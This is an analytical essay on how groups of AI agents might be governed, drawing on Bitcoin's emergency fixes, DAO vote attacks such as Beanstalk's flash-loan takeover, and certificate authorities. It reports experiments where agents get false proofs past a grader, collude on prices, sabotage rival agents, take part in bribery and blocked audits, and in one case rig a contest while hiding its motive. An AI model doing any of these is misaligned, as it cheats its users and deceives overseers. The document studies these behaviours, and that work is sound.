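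Speed would have been a problem for any system of sanctions. During those 27 minutes, the cheats got a false proof accepted about every 48 seconds on average. A panel of peers that gave a warning before a suspension would have struggled to keep up. The organisers of a mathematics contest can strip the cheats of credit the next day and reopen the problems, but they couldn't reverse a theft of money or the leak of a document that way.

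The researchers also argue that repairing the grading program won't solve the problem, because each repair starts another race in which exploiters have the advantage. That may well be true of agents in general, but in this case a sound grading program would have rejected all 34 false proofs without whistleblowers. Policing by peers has more to offer for work that no program can check, such as the translated lease, but a whistleblower would find it much harder to show that anything was wrong there.

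### Peers can enforce the wrong rule

Agents that can sanction one another can use that power to enforce a norm that nobody else wants. Economists use the theory of repeated games to explain cartels as well as honest trade, since a cartel's members also have to deter one another from breaking their agreement. In an experiment by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold the same goods at the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit, and they cooperated at their customers' expense. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

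Identical agents may also abandon cooperation at the same moment. When Anthropic had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected simultaneously, which lowered everyone's score.

A small group can sometimes change a norm for everybody. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, randomly paired language-model agents within populations of usually 24. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list, gaining 100 points if the two letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last few meetings and didn't know they were part of a larger group. With most of the models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

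The 50-point loss works as a punishment by peers, because an agent that departs from the convention loses points at almost every meeting. The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter, regardless of the points they lost. With enough of these committed agents, the rest gave up the old convention and adopted the new one. The share needed depended on the model and on which letter the population started with. Populations of Llama 3, an openly published model from Meta, could need as few as 2 percent, or one agent in 48, while populations of the older Llama 2 could need 67 percent. Populations of Llama 3.1 sometimes dropped the weaker letter without any committed agents. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25 percent.

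Some critics think these results reflect what the models had read about such experiments in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the populations favoured particular letters even when individual agents had no initial preference, and that small committed minorities overturned settled conventions. The dispute makes little difference to policing, because a population that a single agent can tip is fragile whether the model reasoned its way there or remembered it.

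The more serious limitation is that the choice of letter was arbitrary. The agents had no reason to defend the old convention except that others used it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would defend a rule against fraud, which they may also have been trained to respect.

### Agents as officials

Besides relying on neighbours, human societies give some people the job of watching others. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) tried this in simulated governments, where 21 to 28 agents played institutions such as a treasury, a parliament and a supreme court. One version, labelled communist, concentrated power in a small executive. Another, labelled socialist, had an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a formal role for labour organisations. The third, labelled federal, separated the executive, the legislature and the courts, and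 had an audit office. Vedanta and Kumaraguru warn against reading the results as statements about real countries.

A different model then checked the transcripts for abuses such as bribery, falsified records and blocked audits. The table gives the share of runs in which it found at least one abuse. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are small and openly published, and the number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

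| Model | Concentrated executive | Parliament and labour bodies | Separated branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of a government matters more than the choice of model, except where a model fails almost every time. Each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs, but chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between Claude's 10 percent and its 80 percent only about once in 180 tries.

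It is much less clear which part of the structure made the difference. The version with separated branches had the most obvious checks and balances, yet both GPT-5 mini and Claude did badly in it. It also had the most agents, and a single flagged passage made a whole run count as a failure, so part of the difference may come from having more text to flag. When people reviewed a sample of 200 passages, they agreed with 82 percent of the judge's flags, and the judge caught 74 percent of the corruption they found.

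The researchers suggest that a sufficiently capable model can overwhelm any structure, because larger Qwen models failed more often. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are hard to reconcile with this, because it is far more capable than any Qwen model in the table but failed much less often.

They also tried simple safeguards, such as blocking private messages or money transfers, and adding a charter that banned bribes and collusion. These helped in some settings but didn't reliably prevent severe abuse. Vedanta and Kumaraguru recommend logs that people can audit and human oversight of any high-impact action, which would put someone outside the group in charge of the agents doing the policing.

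### When each agent thinks the other is the offender

Unlike DeepMind's whistleblowers, who knew the rule but had no power to enforce it, the agents in an Anthropic experiment had plenty of power but no common rule. Anthropic had three copies of the same model rewrite one program on a shared machine, and assigned each copy a different programming language to translate it into. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each run for up to four hours and did 120 runs per model.

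The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work and assumed it was deliberate. They began to sabotage one another while protecting their own contributions. Some wrote programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's work, while others disabled rivals' accounts or disguised their own malicious code as someone else's.

None of the three had broken its instructions, and each could see its own attacks as a response to the others'. The retaliation that keeps order in a repeated game can also sustain a feud. A mild feud starts when two players both use Tit for Tat and one defects by mistake. From then on, they take turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3.

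How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or hadn't ended when the four hours ran out. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce. In some of those episodes, though, an agent first locked its rivals out by force, then let them back in and made peace. Anthropic warns that a more capable model can also take forceful action sooner.

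In many of the successful truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. In several episodes with Mythos 5, they settled the dispute themselves with a contest to see which version of the program ran best. The agent programming in Rust proposed tests that looked neutral but it expected to win, and reminded itself not to be seen choosing them for that reason. It won, and the other two agents gave up the work their users had assigned.

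## Who repairs the rules when they turn out to be wrong?

The agent that programmed in Rust won a contest after proposing the tests itself. Anyone who can change a system's rules has a similar advantage, so some designers prefer rules that nobody can change. After Tornado Cash's developers gave up control of its pools, no court could make them change the code, but they couldn't have fixed a mistake in it either. Hu and Rong see this as a general problem with blockchain protocols, because whatever stops a government from censoring a protocol also stops people from correcting a harmful rule in it.

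A system without a central controller needs a way for its members to change the rules together. In Bitcoin, somebody publishes a new version of the program and each user decides whether to run it. Many newer projects hold a formal vote instead, and a smart contract carries out the result.

### 184 billion extra coins

Under Bitcoin's rules, a payment can't give out more than it takes in, and there will never be more than 21 million coins. On 15 August 2010, the nodes accepted a payment that took in half a coin and gave out about 184 billion.

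The program stored each amount as a whole number of tiny units, up to a maximum of about 92.2 billion coins. The payment had two outputs just below that size. When the program added them up, the total passed the maximum and wrapped round to slightly less than zero. Each output was positive and the total was less than half a coin, so the payment passed both checks. Bitcoin Institute's *Value overflow incident* (2010) argues that somebody must have built the payment deliberately, since an ordinary wallet would never produce such amounts.

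The developers worked out the repair in a public forum thread, *overflow bug SERIOUS*, started by a user called lfm. Gavin Andresen, another developer, posted a rough patch. Nakamoto posted a better one, which rejected any payment of more than 21 million coins, and asked whether it looked right. Andresen said it did. Nakamoto also asked miners to stop work for a while, but one user thought the community was already too big and scattered for "voluntary quick action on anything". According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*, the corrected program was out within five hours of the discovery.

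So one person wrote the new rule and another approved it. Others followed partly because they trusted Nakamoto, but the design of the change also helped. The new rule was stricter than the old one, so old nodes also accepted blocks that obeyed it. Once most of the mining power had upgraded, the corrected record was practically certain to overtake the bad one, and the old nodes would then switch to it automatically. This happened the next day, 53 blocks after the bad payment. Engineers call such a change a soft fork. The hard fork after the DAO attack left those who refused it on a separate chain.

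### Thirty-nine minutes in March 2013

The 2013 emergency came from a rule that nobody knew existed. Versions of the program up to 0.7 used a database that could lock only a limited number of entries at once. Version 0.8 switched to a database without this limit. On 11 March a miner produced a block that needed more locks than many older nodes allowed. Those nodes rejected it while the new version accepted it, so the record split in two. Andresen (2013) estimates in *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* that about 60 percent of the mining power was on the new version's branch.

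Asking everyone to upgrade would have been a mistake, although it was the obvious remedy and the old version was already showing a warning that suggested it. The new version could read both branches, but the old version could read only its own. If the old branch pulled ahead, everybody would therefore end up on it, but if the new branch stayed ahead, the split would last until the last user of the old version upgraded.

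*Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reproduces the developers' online chat. Luke Dashjr recognised the split and 16 minutes later pointed out why going back to the older software version was better. Pieter Wuille agreed. Andresen, the lead developer, objected that the majority of mining power is supposed to win. He and Jeff Garzik took 39 minutes in all to agree.

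The operator of BTC Guild, a mining pool with 20 to 30 percent of the mining power, happened to be in the chat and offered to switch to the old branch. If the pool had 25 percent, its move would have turned a 60–40 majority for the new branch into a 65–35 majority for the old one. Another large pool, Slush, also switched. The developers also told miners to stop using version 0.8 in an alert sent to every node.

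Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013) reports that the split lasted about six hours. Miners lost 24 blocks, worth 26,000 dollars, and one user spent 10,000 dollars twice, apparently as an experiment.

Four developers and two pool operators made the main decisions, and they were lucky with the timing. The operator of one other pool was about to board a plane, and another operator had to take the children to school.

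### Could anyone have said no?

Supporters of decentralisation can reply that nobody gave an order in either emergency. The developers could persuade people but not compel them. Bitcoin Magazine adds that a pool's operator has power only while miners choose to stay, and they can move to another pool almost instantly. In 2011 they left a pool called Deepbit in large numbers whenever it passed half of the total mining power.

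That check needs time, though, and in 2013 there was very little. BTC Guild's operator offered to switch, got the developers' agreement and announced the move within eight minutes. Few of the pool's members could have known about it in time to leave.

Sources disagree about whether there was so little time. Princeton CITP argues that a delay of even a few hours might have been too long, because enough miners would have upgraded that no single pool could have overturned the new branch. Bitcoin Magazine argues that Bitcoin would have survived without any action by the developers, though users of the old version would have had some inconvenience. Princeton CITP's view seems more plausible, since many miners left their machines unattended and merchants on the losing branch could have been cheated for days.

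When one operator, BTC Guild, moved to the old branch, it also became unprofitable for other miners to refuse. Before that, a small miner who went back alone risked losing the reward for any block it found. Afterwards, miners who stayed on the new branch were likely to lose theirs, about 1,100 dollars a block. In 2010 the old nodes had switched automatically, so persuading most of the miners was enough to make the rest follow.

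The reply is stronger when people disagree about what they want. Princeton CITP contrasts the fork with the long dispute over how large Bitcoin's blocks should be, which the developers couldn't settle. The parties had different goals and nobody they all trusted to make an economic decision. The developers' authority apparently covered only repairs that nearly everybody wanted. This limits their power, but it also means Bitcoin has no quick way to correct a rule that harms some users and benefits others.

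Bitcoin Magazine suggests that the network could depend less on its developers if it had several independently written programs. If five programs had been equally popular, the one with the hidden limit would have split off with a fifth of the mining power, and the rest would have carried on. Mixing model families follows the same idea, and both fail if several programs or models share a mistake. The network would also split more often, though the splits would be smaller.

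### Borrowed votes

A formal vote looks fairer than a conversation among whoever is online. Organisations that decide by formal vote are called decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, after the fund that lost its money in 2016. Their members usually get one vote for each token they own, because one vote per account would invite Sybil attacks.

Beanstalk, a project on Ethereum that issued a digital dollar, let its members pass emergency proposals with a two-thirds majority after a wait of 24 hours. In April 2022 an attacker used this procedure to empty it. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* and Halborn, a security company, describe the steps:

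1. The attacker made a small deposit, which gave them the right to submit proposals, and proposed that Beanstalk send them its funds.
2. They waited for 24 hours.
3. They took out a flash loan, which needs no security because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't, the whole transaction is cancelled, so the lender can't lose the money.
4. They exchanged the loan for tokens that carried more than two-thirds of the votes, and approved their own proposal.
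5. The contract paid out, and the attacker repaid the loan.

The last three steps took place in a single transaction. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* puts the loan at over a billion dollars. Beanstalk lost about 182 million dollars, of which the attacker kept about 76 million. As in the attack on The DAO, the contract ran exactly as coded. The project's leaders admitted in a statement quoted by The Paypers that their way of counting votes wasn't resistant to flash loans. An outside company had audited Beanstalk's code, but it said the exploited code differed from what it had checked, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. Beanstalk's developers disputed this.

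A contract can block flash-loan attacks by counting only votes held before the proposal. An attacker then has to own tokens for longer, but this may still be cheap when few people vote. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*, a 2024 survey, describes an attacker who bought 4 percent of the tokens of the project Yuan Finance and used them to pass a proposal that handed over control. In another case, someone proposed taking over the lending project Venus and promised the proposal's supporters tokens worth $29 million.

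Turnout is often low, as it was in Ethereum's poll on the DAO fork. Hu and Rong list low turnout and the dominance of wealthy holders among the well-documented problems of DAOs. If holders of 10 percent of the tokens vote, anyone with slightly over 5 percent can decide the result. Requiring a higher turnout makes this harder, but it also makes repairs harder to pass.

### Voting with other people's coins

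Steem, a blockchain for social media, was run by 20 elected "witnesses", who produced its blocks and decided which version of the software to use. Votes were weighted by the number of coins a holder had locked up. Each holder could cast a full-weight vote for up to 30 candidates, so the largest bloc of voters could fill all 20 seats. Even before the takeover, *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) found that the seats rarely changed hands and that a few large holders might control them.

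In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of Tron, another blockchain, acquired 30 percent of Steem's coins, according to *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*. The witnesses then froze his coins. They saw this as a defence against a takeover, but Sun could reasonably say they had seized his property without a trial.

Press reports at the time said several exchanges then helped Sun replace the witnesses by voting with coins that customers had deposited. The customers still owned the coins economically, but the exchanges held the keys, and Steem's software counted the votes of whoever held the keys. Many users later left for a copy of the blockchain called Hive.

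Steem returned locked coins to their holders in weekly instalments, over 13 weeks in the example given in *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020). The delay was meant to give voters a reason to care about the system's future. But an exchange that locks up its customers' coins passes much of the risk of locking them on to the customers, who may be unable to withdraw their money.

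### What the remedies give back to a centre

A delay before a change takes effect gives members time to read it and leave if they dislike it, without putting anyone in charge. But the Beanstalk proposal was public for 24 hours and nobody stopped it, so a delay does little unless somebody reads the proposals and can act on them. A delay also holds up good changes. If Bitcoin's 2010 fix had required a two-day wait, the 184 billion coins would have stayed on the record for at least that long. Designers therefore add a faster route for emergencies, and the Beanstalk attacker used that route.

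A pause key avoids some of this conflict by letting a few people stop the system quickly without letting them change its rules. Nakamoto built something like it after the 2010 bug. In *Development of alert system*, Nakamoto described warnings signed with a secret key "that only I have". An alert would also disable six commands that automated websites used to handle money, so that the sites would stop trading until someone had investigated.

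Several users objected. One asked whether a government could arrest Nakamoto and use the key to shut down the network. Another replied that the code was public, so anyone worried about this could put their own key in the program. A third pointed out that not every user is a programmer. Nakamoto left the pause enabled by default but gave users a switch to disable it.

By 2011 the alerts could only display messages. One participant on the Bitcoin development mailing list wrote that only Nakamoto and Andresen had the key, but another mentioned having a copy too. The developers eventually removed the alert system.

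A project can reduce the risk of a single key by giving keys to nine people and requiring five of them to agree. This makes it harder to bribe or arrest enough of them, but five people must be awake and reachable. After the 2013 fork, Bitcoin's developers checked that the holders of the alert key could contact one another and were spread across time zones. A committee of any size with a pause key restores the central controller's power to stop actions. It can also do harm by stopping the wrong thing, such as payments just as a borrower needs to make one.

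A veto council has less power than a committee that can change the rules, because it can only block changes that the members have already approved. It could have saved Beanstalk if it had read the proposal within the 24 hours. But unless the rules exclude such proposals from the veto, the council can also block any proposal to abolish it or replace its members, which gives it the final say over who governs even if it can't propose anything itself.

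Expiry dates can limit these powers. If a pause key stops working after a year unless the members renew it, its holders can't keep it just because members forget to vote. Hu and Rong recommend such sunset clauses for protocols in general. Bitcoin's developers used one in 2013, when they released version 0.8.1 with stricter limits on blocks for two months to give people with older versions time to upgrade. That worked because everyone knew what should happen afterwards. But an expiry date on a rule against fraud, for example, gives power to anyone who can block the renewal, including fraudsters with enough votes.

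### Hours against minutes

All these procedures take time, and a bad technique can spread through a group of agents faster than people can respond.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin's developers agree on a remedy in 2013 | 39 minutes |
| Nakamoto releases the corrected program in 2010 | Up to 5 hours |
| Beanstalk's wait for emergency proposals | 24 hours |
| Ethereum's users adopt the DAO fork | 33 days |
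| DeepMind's agents exhaust the remaining problems with a trick | 27 minutes |

The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because DeepMind's agents were in a small test with a shared library. The trick might have spread more slowly among agents that belonged to different companies. But in 2013 the developers took 39 minutes just to agree, even though the most important people were already in the same chat.

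Agents could also adopt a repair much faster than Bitcoin's users did, because a correction could reach every agent in seconds if they all installed new rules automatically. A user suggested automatic updates for Bitcoin in 2010, during the discussion of the alert system, and others objected to any change that users hadn't confirmed. Waiting for each owner's consent would be riskier with agents that can do serious damage in half an hour. But whoever signed the updates could change any rule in every agent at once, whereas Nakamoto's key could only display a warning and disable six commands.

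## How small can the central part be?

Some designs give the centre even less power than Nakamoto's alert key did. The centre only keeps a record or gives a ruling, and the members do all the punishing.

### A judge with no police

Merchants from all over Europe traded at the fairs of Champagne in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Two of them might never meet again, and no state could chase a cheat across the continent. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed how a private judge, the "law merchant", could have kept such traders honest without the power to arrest anyone or seize anything. In their model, a round of trade goes like this:

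1. Each trader may pay the judge a fee to find out whether his partner has ignored an earlier judgment. Both traders know who has paid.
2. They trade, and either may cheat.
3. If one cheats, the other may complain, provided he paid the fee. Complaining costs something too.
4. The judge decides who is right and tells a cheat how much to pay.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. If he refuses, the judge writes it down.

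Nobody trades honestly with someone on the judge's list, so a trader who refuses to pay a judgment loses his future business. Traders keep paying the judge's fee because a trader who hasn't paid it can't bring a complaint, and his partner knows this and cheats him. The boycott no longer depends on gossip, since a trader has to ask only one person, the judge, about each new partner.

The judge's fee has to be small, though, because it reduces the value of the future trades an agent would lose by refusing to pay a judgment. In the earlier example, an agent could gain 10 by cheating, and its future honest trades were worth 18 (nine rounds at 2 each). If the judge charges 0.5 per round, those trades are worth 13.5. Any judgment between 10 and 13.5 then works, because it takes away the gain and the agent would still rather pay it than lose the trades. If the judge charges 1 per round, the trades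 are worth only 9 and the system fails, because the agent would ignore any judgment above 9 and a smaller one wouldn't deter it from taking 10.

Agents should need a lower fee than merchants did, since looking up a record takes a computer almost no work. Identity is a bigger problem for agents. If a new identity restores half of an agent's lost standing, the agent loses at most 9 by refusing to pay, even when the judge works for free, so no judgment can deter it from cheating. The judge also has to be able to tell, with reasonable effort, who cheated, which is easy for a missed deadline and hard for the translated lease.

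The model also needs an honest judge. Aeon's *Institutions are how we scale up cooperation among millions* describes this as the general problem with institutions, which rely on guardians whose own cooperation must also be secured. Milgrom and colleagues offer a partial answer. In their model, a judge who lives off fees does not extort money from honest traders because they would stop coming.

The historical evidence for the model is weaker than the mathematics. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the counts of Champagne and their officials policed the fairs and enforced contracts there, so the merchants did have a ruler who could use force. Their argument removes the model's best-known example, though it doesn't refute the model itself.

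### One list of what counts as cheating

In *What Is Law?*, Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast (2012) gave the centre a different role, classifying conduct as acceptable or wrongful, and left the members to decide for themselves whether to act on its classifications.

Suppose a translation agent has two regular clients and can save 10 by not checking legal terms. Each client's business is worth 6 to the agent per round. If one client boycotts it for a round, the agent still comes out ahead, but if both do, it loses 12, which is more than it saved. A boycott costs each client 1, so neither wants to boycott alone. They also disagree about what the agent owes them, since one thinks skipping the check is fraud and the other cares only about late delivery.

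A public list that counts both as cheating solves this. Each client boycotts over the other's complaint because it expects the same help with its own. It will do so only if the list is close enough to its own view of right and wrong and it believes the other client follows the same list. Hadfield and Weingast argue that this is why legal systems tend to have public, clear and stable rules, and one recognised authority on what they mean. With two rival lists, neither client could predict what the other would do.

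Language-model agents may be good at coordination, since they settle on shared conventions quickly. Their owners are a bigger difficulty. A client's owner who wants the lease translated today may not want its agent to pay more elsewhere because a translator delivered late to somebody else. ERC-8183 doesn't produce a common list either, because each pair of agents picks its own evaluator and everyone else has to decide which evaluators to believe. A boycott is also useless against offenders that need no partners, like the cheats in DeepMind's mathematics experiment.

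How small the central part can be probably also depends on the size of the community. *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, a study of game servers run by their own users, found that the larger successful communities had more rules and relied more on ones that concentrate power in administrators. This is a correlation among human players, but it suggests that a centre with no power to enforce its decisions is harder to sustain as a community grows.

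### A centre that can fine

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger centre on language models. Two agents ran competing firms. Both firms could make the same two goods, but each could make one of them more cheaply than its rival. In each round the agents decided how much of each good to make, and the price fell as total output rose.

If the two firms compete, both make some of each good. They can earn more by dividing the market, so that each makes only the good it can make more cheaply. Under the costs and demand reported for the study that this experiment replicates, each firm earns about 1,444 per round if they compete and 1,800 if they divide the market perfectly, but buyers then get 18 percent less of both goods. The agents could not talk to each other, but each could see what the other had produced.

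The study compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules. In the second, their instructions included a written constitution that forbade collusion. In the third, a "governance graph" listed the states a firm could be in (active, warned, fined or suspended) and what moved it between them, and a program enforced these rules. Each condition had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of three small models from 2025.

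| | No governance | Written constitution | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average on a scale from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The average fell in all six pairings under the graph. If the graph made no difference, all six would move in the same direction only about one time in 32. With the constitution, pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents colluded less, but pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more. Mixing models from different developers didn't reliably prevent collusion either.

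The fines were large enough to explain the result. The lowest took 35 percent of a firm's profit for the round (630 out of 1,800), and the highest took all of it. Dividing the market gains a firm only about 356, so a firm that cared only about money would stop if it expected even the lowest fine in more than about 56 percent of rounds. Across the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times.

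I am more cautious about what the agents learned. Every round they received a notice of what the program was monitoring, their current status and how to recover, so better information may account for part of the improvement. The collusion scale also uses the same two kinds of measure on which the program based its penalties: how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each good. If both firms instead cut their competitive output of both goods by a fifth, each would earn about 1,586, 10 percent more than under competition, and neither measure would change. The program might have detected the cut, because it also looked for firms that moved together, but the scale would have recorded no collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

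The controller in this experiment is about as central as one can be. It sees everything both firms produce, and it alone can fine a firm or force its production to zero. The firms can earn back good standing, but they can't appeal, vote on the rules or leave. But the controller can do only what the published graph allows, and it records each step in a log that nobody can rewrite. It rejected 244 requests for suspension because the conditions weren't met. The experiment is good evidence that enforcement works better than a prohibition in the instructions, but it provides no evidence that agents can do without an enforcer.

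| Job | Law merchant | Public list | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting members | Nobody | Nobody | The researchers, though the program can suspend a firm |
| Stopping breaches | The traders | The members | The program |
| Interpreting the rules | The judge | The body that keeps the list | The program, by fixed thresholds |
| Changing the rules | Custom | The body that keeps the list | The researchers, between runs |

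The centre interprets the rules in all three. This job is hard to hand over to the members, because they can't punish an offender together if they disagree about what the offence was.

### One owner, a federation, or nobody

The researchers could build such a strong centre because both firms ran on their computers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum amount of governance that all the agents have in common. Singular governance, with one owner, is the first. In the second, federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The third is the open environment, where agents deal with strangers over public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. The controls move further out of an organisation's reach with each tier. Roughly, this leaves the following powers:

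| Tier | Example | What someone can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | An insurer's own claims-processing agents | The owner can block any action, inspect any agent and switch it off |
| Federation | A marketplace that several companies share | The marketplace can refuse entry, hold deposits and suspend an agent, but can't switch it off elsewhere |
| Open environment | Agents on the open internet | Each owner can restrict its own agents and refuse to deal with others |

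The tier depends on the minimum, so one outsider can change it. If fifty agents share a set of rules and one of them starts taking offers from the open internet, the group has to deal with an outside agent that never accepted those rules.

A single owner can control a system but may not use that control. OpenAI had turned off some of its own safeguards before the attack on Hugging Face. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that, as a last resort, someone could have shut down OpenAI's computers. It predicts that agents that pay their own bills, as Spore.fun's do, will eventually spread copies of themselves across so many providers that nobody could shut them all down. These agents would belong to the third tier and would not even have an owner to restrict them.

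A federation looks like the most promising tier for a small centre, because its members can agree on exactly which powers to give up. But the centre would most need some power to enforce the agreed rules when the people behind an agent break them, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* excludes those cases.

### Dividing the powers

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a vast economy of agents, closely connected to the human economy, is on course to appear without anyone designing it. In response, Baronchelli asks who would govern such an economy. He thinks the most likely outcome is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. In November 2026 he proposed dividing power among different institutions instead, as markets do. In share trading, for example, an exchange can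 halt trading for a few seconds, but a regulator oversees the exchange, and courts decide who committed fraud.

The translators' marketplace could work this way too. One body would register agents, another would hold deposits, a third would hear disputes, and the members would vote on new rules. None of them alone could ruin an honest translator. If two independent bodies must agree to expel an agent, and each has a 5 percent chance of agreeing wrongly, a wrongful expulsion goes through once in 400 cases. But dividing power this way also slows the system down. If each body has a 5 percent chance of responding too late, almost 10 percent of justified expulsions come too late.

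The bodies can disagree about which of them should decide a case. Suppose the registry removes a translator for using a false name, and the disputes body orders the registry to reinstate the translator. Someone has to decide whose decision stands, and whoever does so holds a good deal of central power, even if they rarely use it. National constitutions usually give this power to a court.

Designers have started to borrow from such arrangements. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) treats historical governments as designs for groups of agents and compares them by who proposes, reviews and executes, and by how errors are corrected. The comparison leaves out who may join, which a government with a settled population can often take for granted but a marketplace can't. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* uses separate parts of a company's software to decide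 on, issue and check permissions. This protects the company if one part fails, but the company still owns every part, and the design hasn't been measured in practice. Ghoroghi instead divides rules by level. Ordinary rules, such as tariffs, are easy to change, while changing the rules that govern those changes requires a more demanding procedure.

Baronchelli's own test is whether a person harmed by the combined effect of many agents can reach someone with the authority to fix the harm. This is better than counting institutions, but it works only for people who know they have been harmed. He cites an Anthropic trial in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $38 with a weaker agent and $65 with a stronger one. People with the weaker agent got worse deals but rated them about as fair as everyone else rated theirs,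 so they would have had no reason to complain.

### Is there a minimum number of layers?

Fernandez (2026), in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, claims to have proved that governance can't be simplified below four layers:

1. A check that approves and carries out a request in one step, so that nothing can change in between.
2. Enforcement that remembers what each agent has done.
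3. A monitor that compares an agent's behaviour with how it behaved when it joined.
4. An allocator that divides access fairly among the agents' owners.

The theorem assumes that each layer has a limited memory and passes only limited summaries to the others, which is true of any real computer. But the proof considers only these four layers, removing each in turn and showing that the system loses the guarantee that layer provided. This can't rule out a different design in which one layer does two jobs. Fernandez's own construction joins the first two layers into a single machine with a limited memory, which fits the paper's definition of a layer and would bring the count to three.

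The test results are also less clear than the theorem. Without the first layer, the system still met that layer's guarantee in 19 of 20 trials and the other three guarantees in all 20. Fernandez replies that the requests in the test were well-formed, and that an attacker could still exploit a gap between checking a request and carrying it out. That is a fair point about security, but a test that used only well-formed requests doesn't support the claim that all four layers are necessary.

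A smaller result in the paper, about Sybil attacks, is more useful here. In one experiment, one of three owners ran eight of the twelve agents. That owner got two-thirds of the access when the system divided it equally among agents, but one-third when the system divided it equally among owners.

This works only if somebody keeps an accurate list of who owns which agent. Fernandez assumes that the list is correct and that nobody joins or leaves. Those assumptions are reasonable inside a company but not in an open system. If the greedy owner registers the eight agents under eight different names, the system counts ten owners and gives him 80 percent, which is more than he got when it ignored ownership. So the paper supports the need for a trustworthy list of owners much better than it supports the need for four layers.

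### DigiNotar

The web shows what can happen when such a register goes wrong. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it has to check that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities vouch for this by signing certificates, much as registries do for routes in RPKI. In 2011 a browser would accept a certificate for almost any website from any authority on its list.

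In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over the systems of DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority. The intruder issued at least 531 false certificates, according to Fox-IT, the security company that investigated. Somebody used one of them to pose as Google. Fox-IT traced about 300,000 internet addresses whose users had encountered it, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it didn't warn the public. The Google certificate came to light in late August because Chrome had a built-in list of Google's real keys and warned a user in Iran, who reported it.

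Neither Google nor those users had chosen DigiNotar. Choosing the most careful authority in the world would not have made Google safer, because an attacker needed to breach only the most careless one. If there are fifty authorities and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a breach like this, the chance of at least one is 39 percent. Having many centres is therefore no protection if each can do the whole job alone. In the marketplace with two bodies, by contrast, a wrongful expulsion required both to fail.

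The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it was bankrupt by the end of September. This punishment also affected its honest customers. The Dutch government had used DigiNotar for many of its websites and had to replace their certificates in a hurry.

### Anyone can look, but a few companies decide

Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, published as an internet specification in 2013. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which return signed receipts. Browsers that enforce the system refuse a certificate without receipts, so an intruder who wants them to accept a false certificate has to publish it where the real site's owner can find it.

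The logs don't have to be completely trustworthy. Each one combines the fingerprints of its certificates in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. Anyone who has an earlier version of that fingerprint can check that the log hasn't altered or removed any entries since then. A log of a billion certificates has to supply only about 30 fingerprints to prove that it contains a particular one.

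This has worked against a much larger authority than DigiNotar. In 2015 people checking the logs found that Symantec, then one of the biggest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Investigators later found many more problems, and by the end of 2018 Chrome and Firefox had stopped accepting certificates from Symantec's old system.

The logs only help if somebody reads them. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare acknowledged that Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of people use. The certificates were in the public logs, some of them for more than a year. Cloudflare runs a service that alerts website owners to unauthorised certificates, but it had failed to notice the ones issued for its own address.

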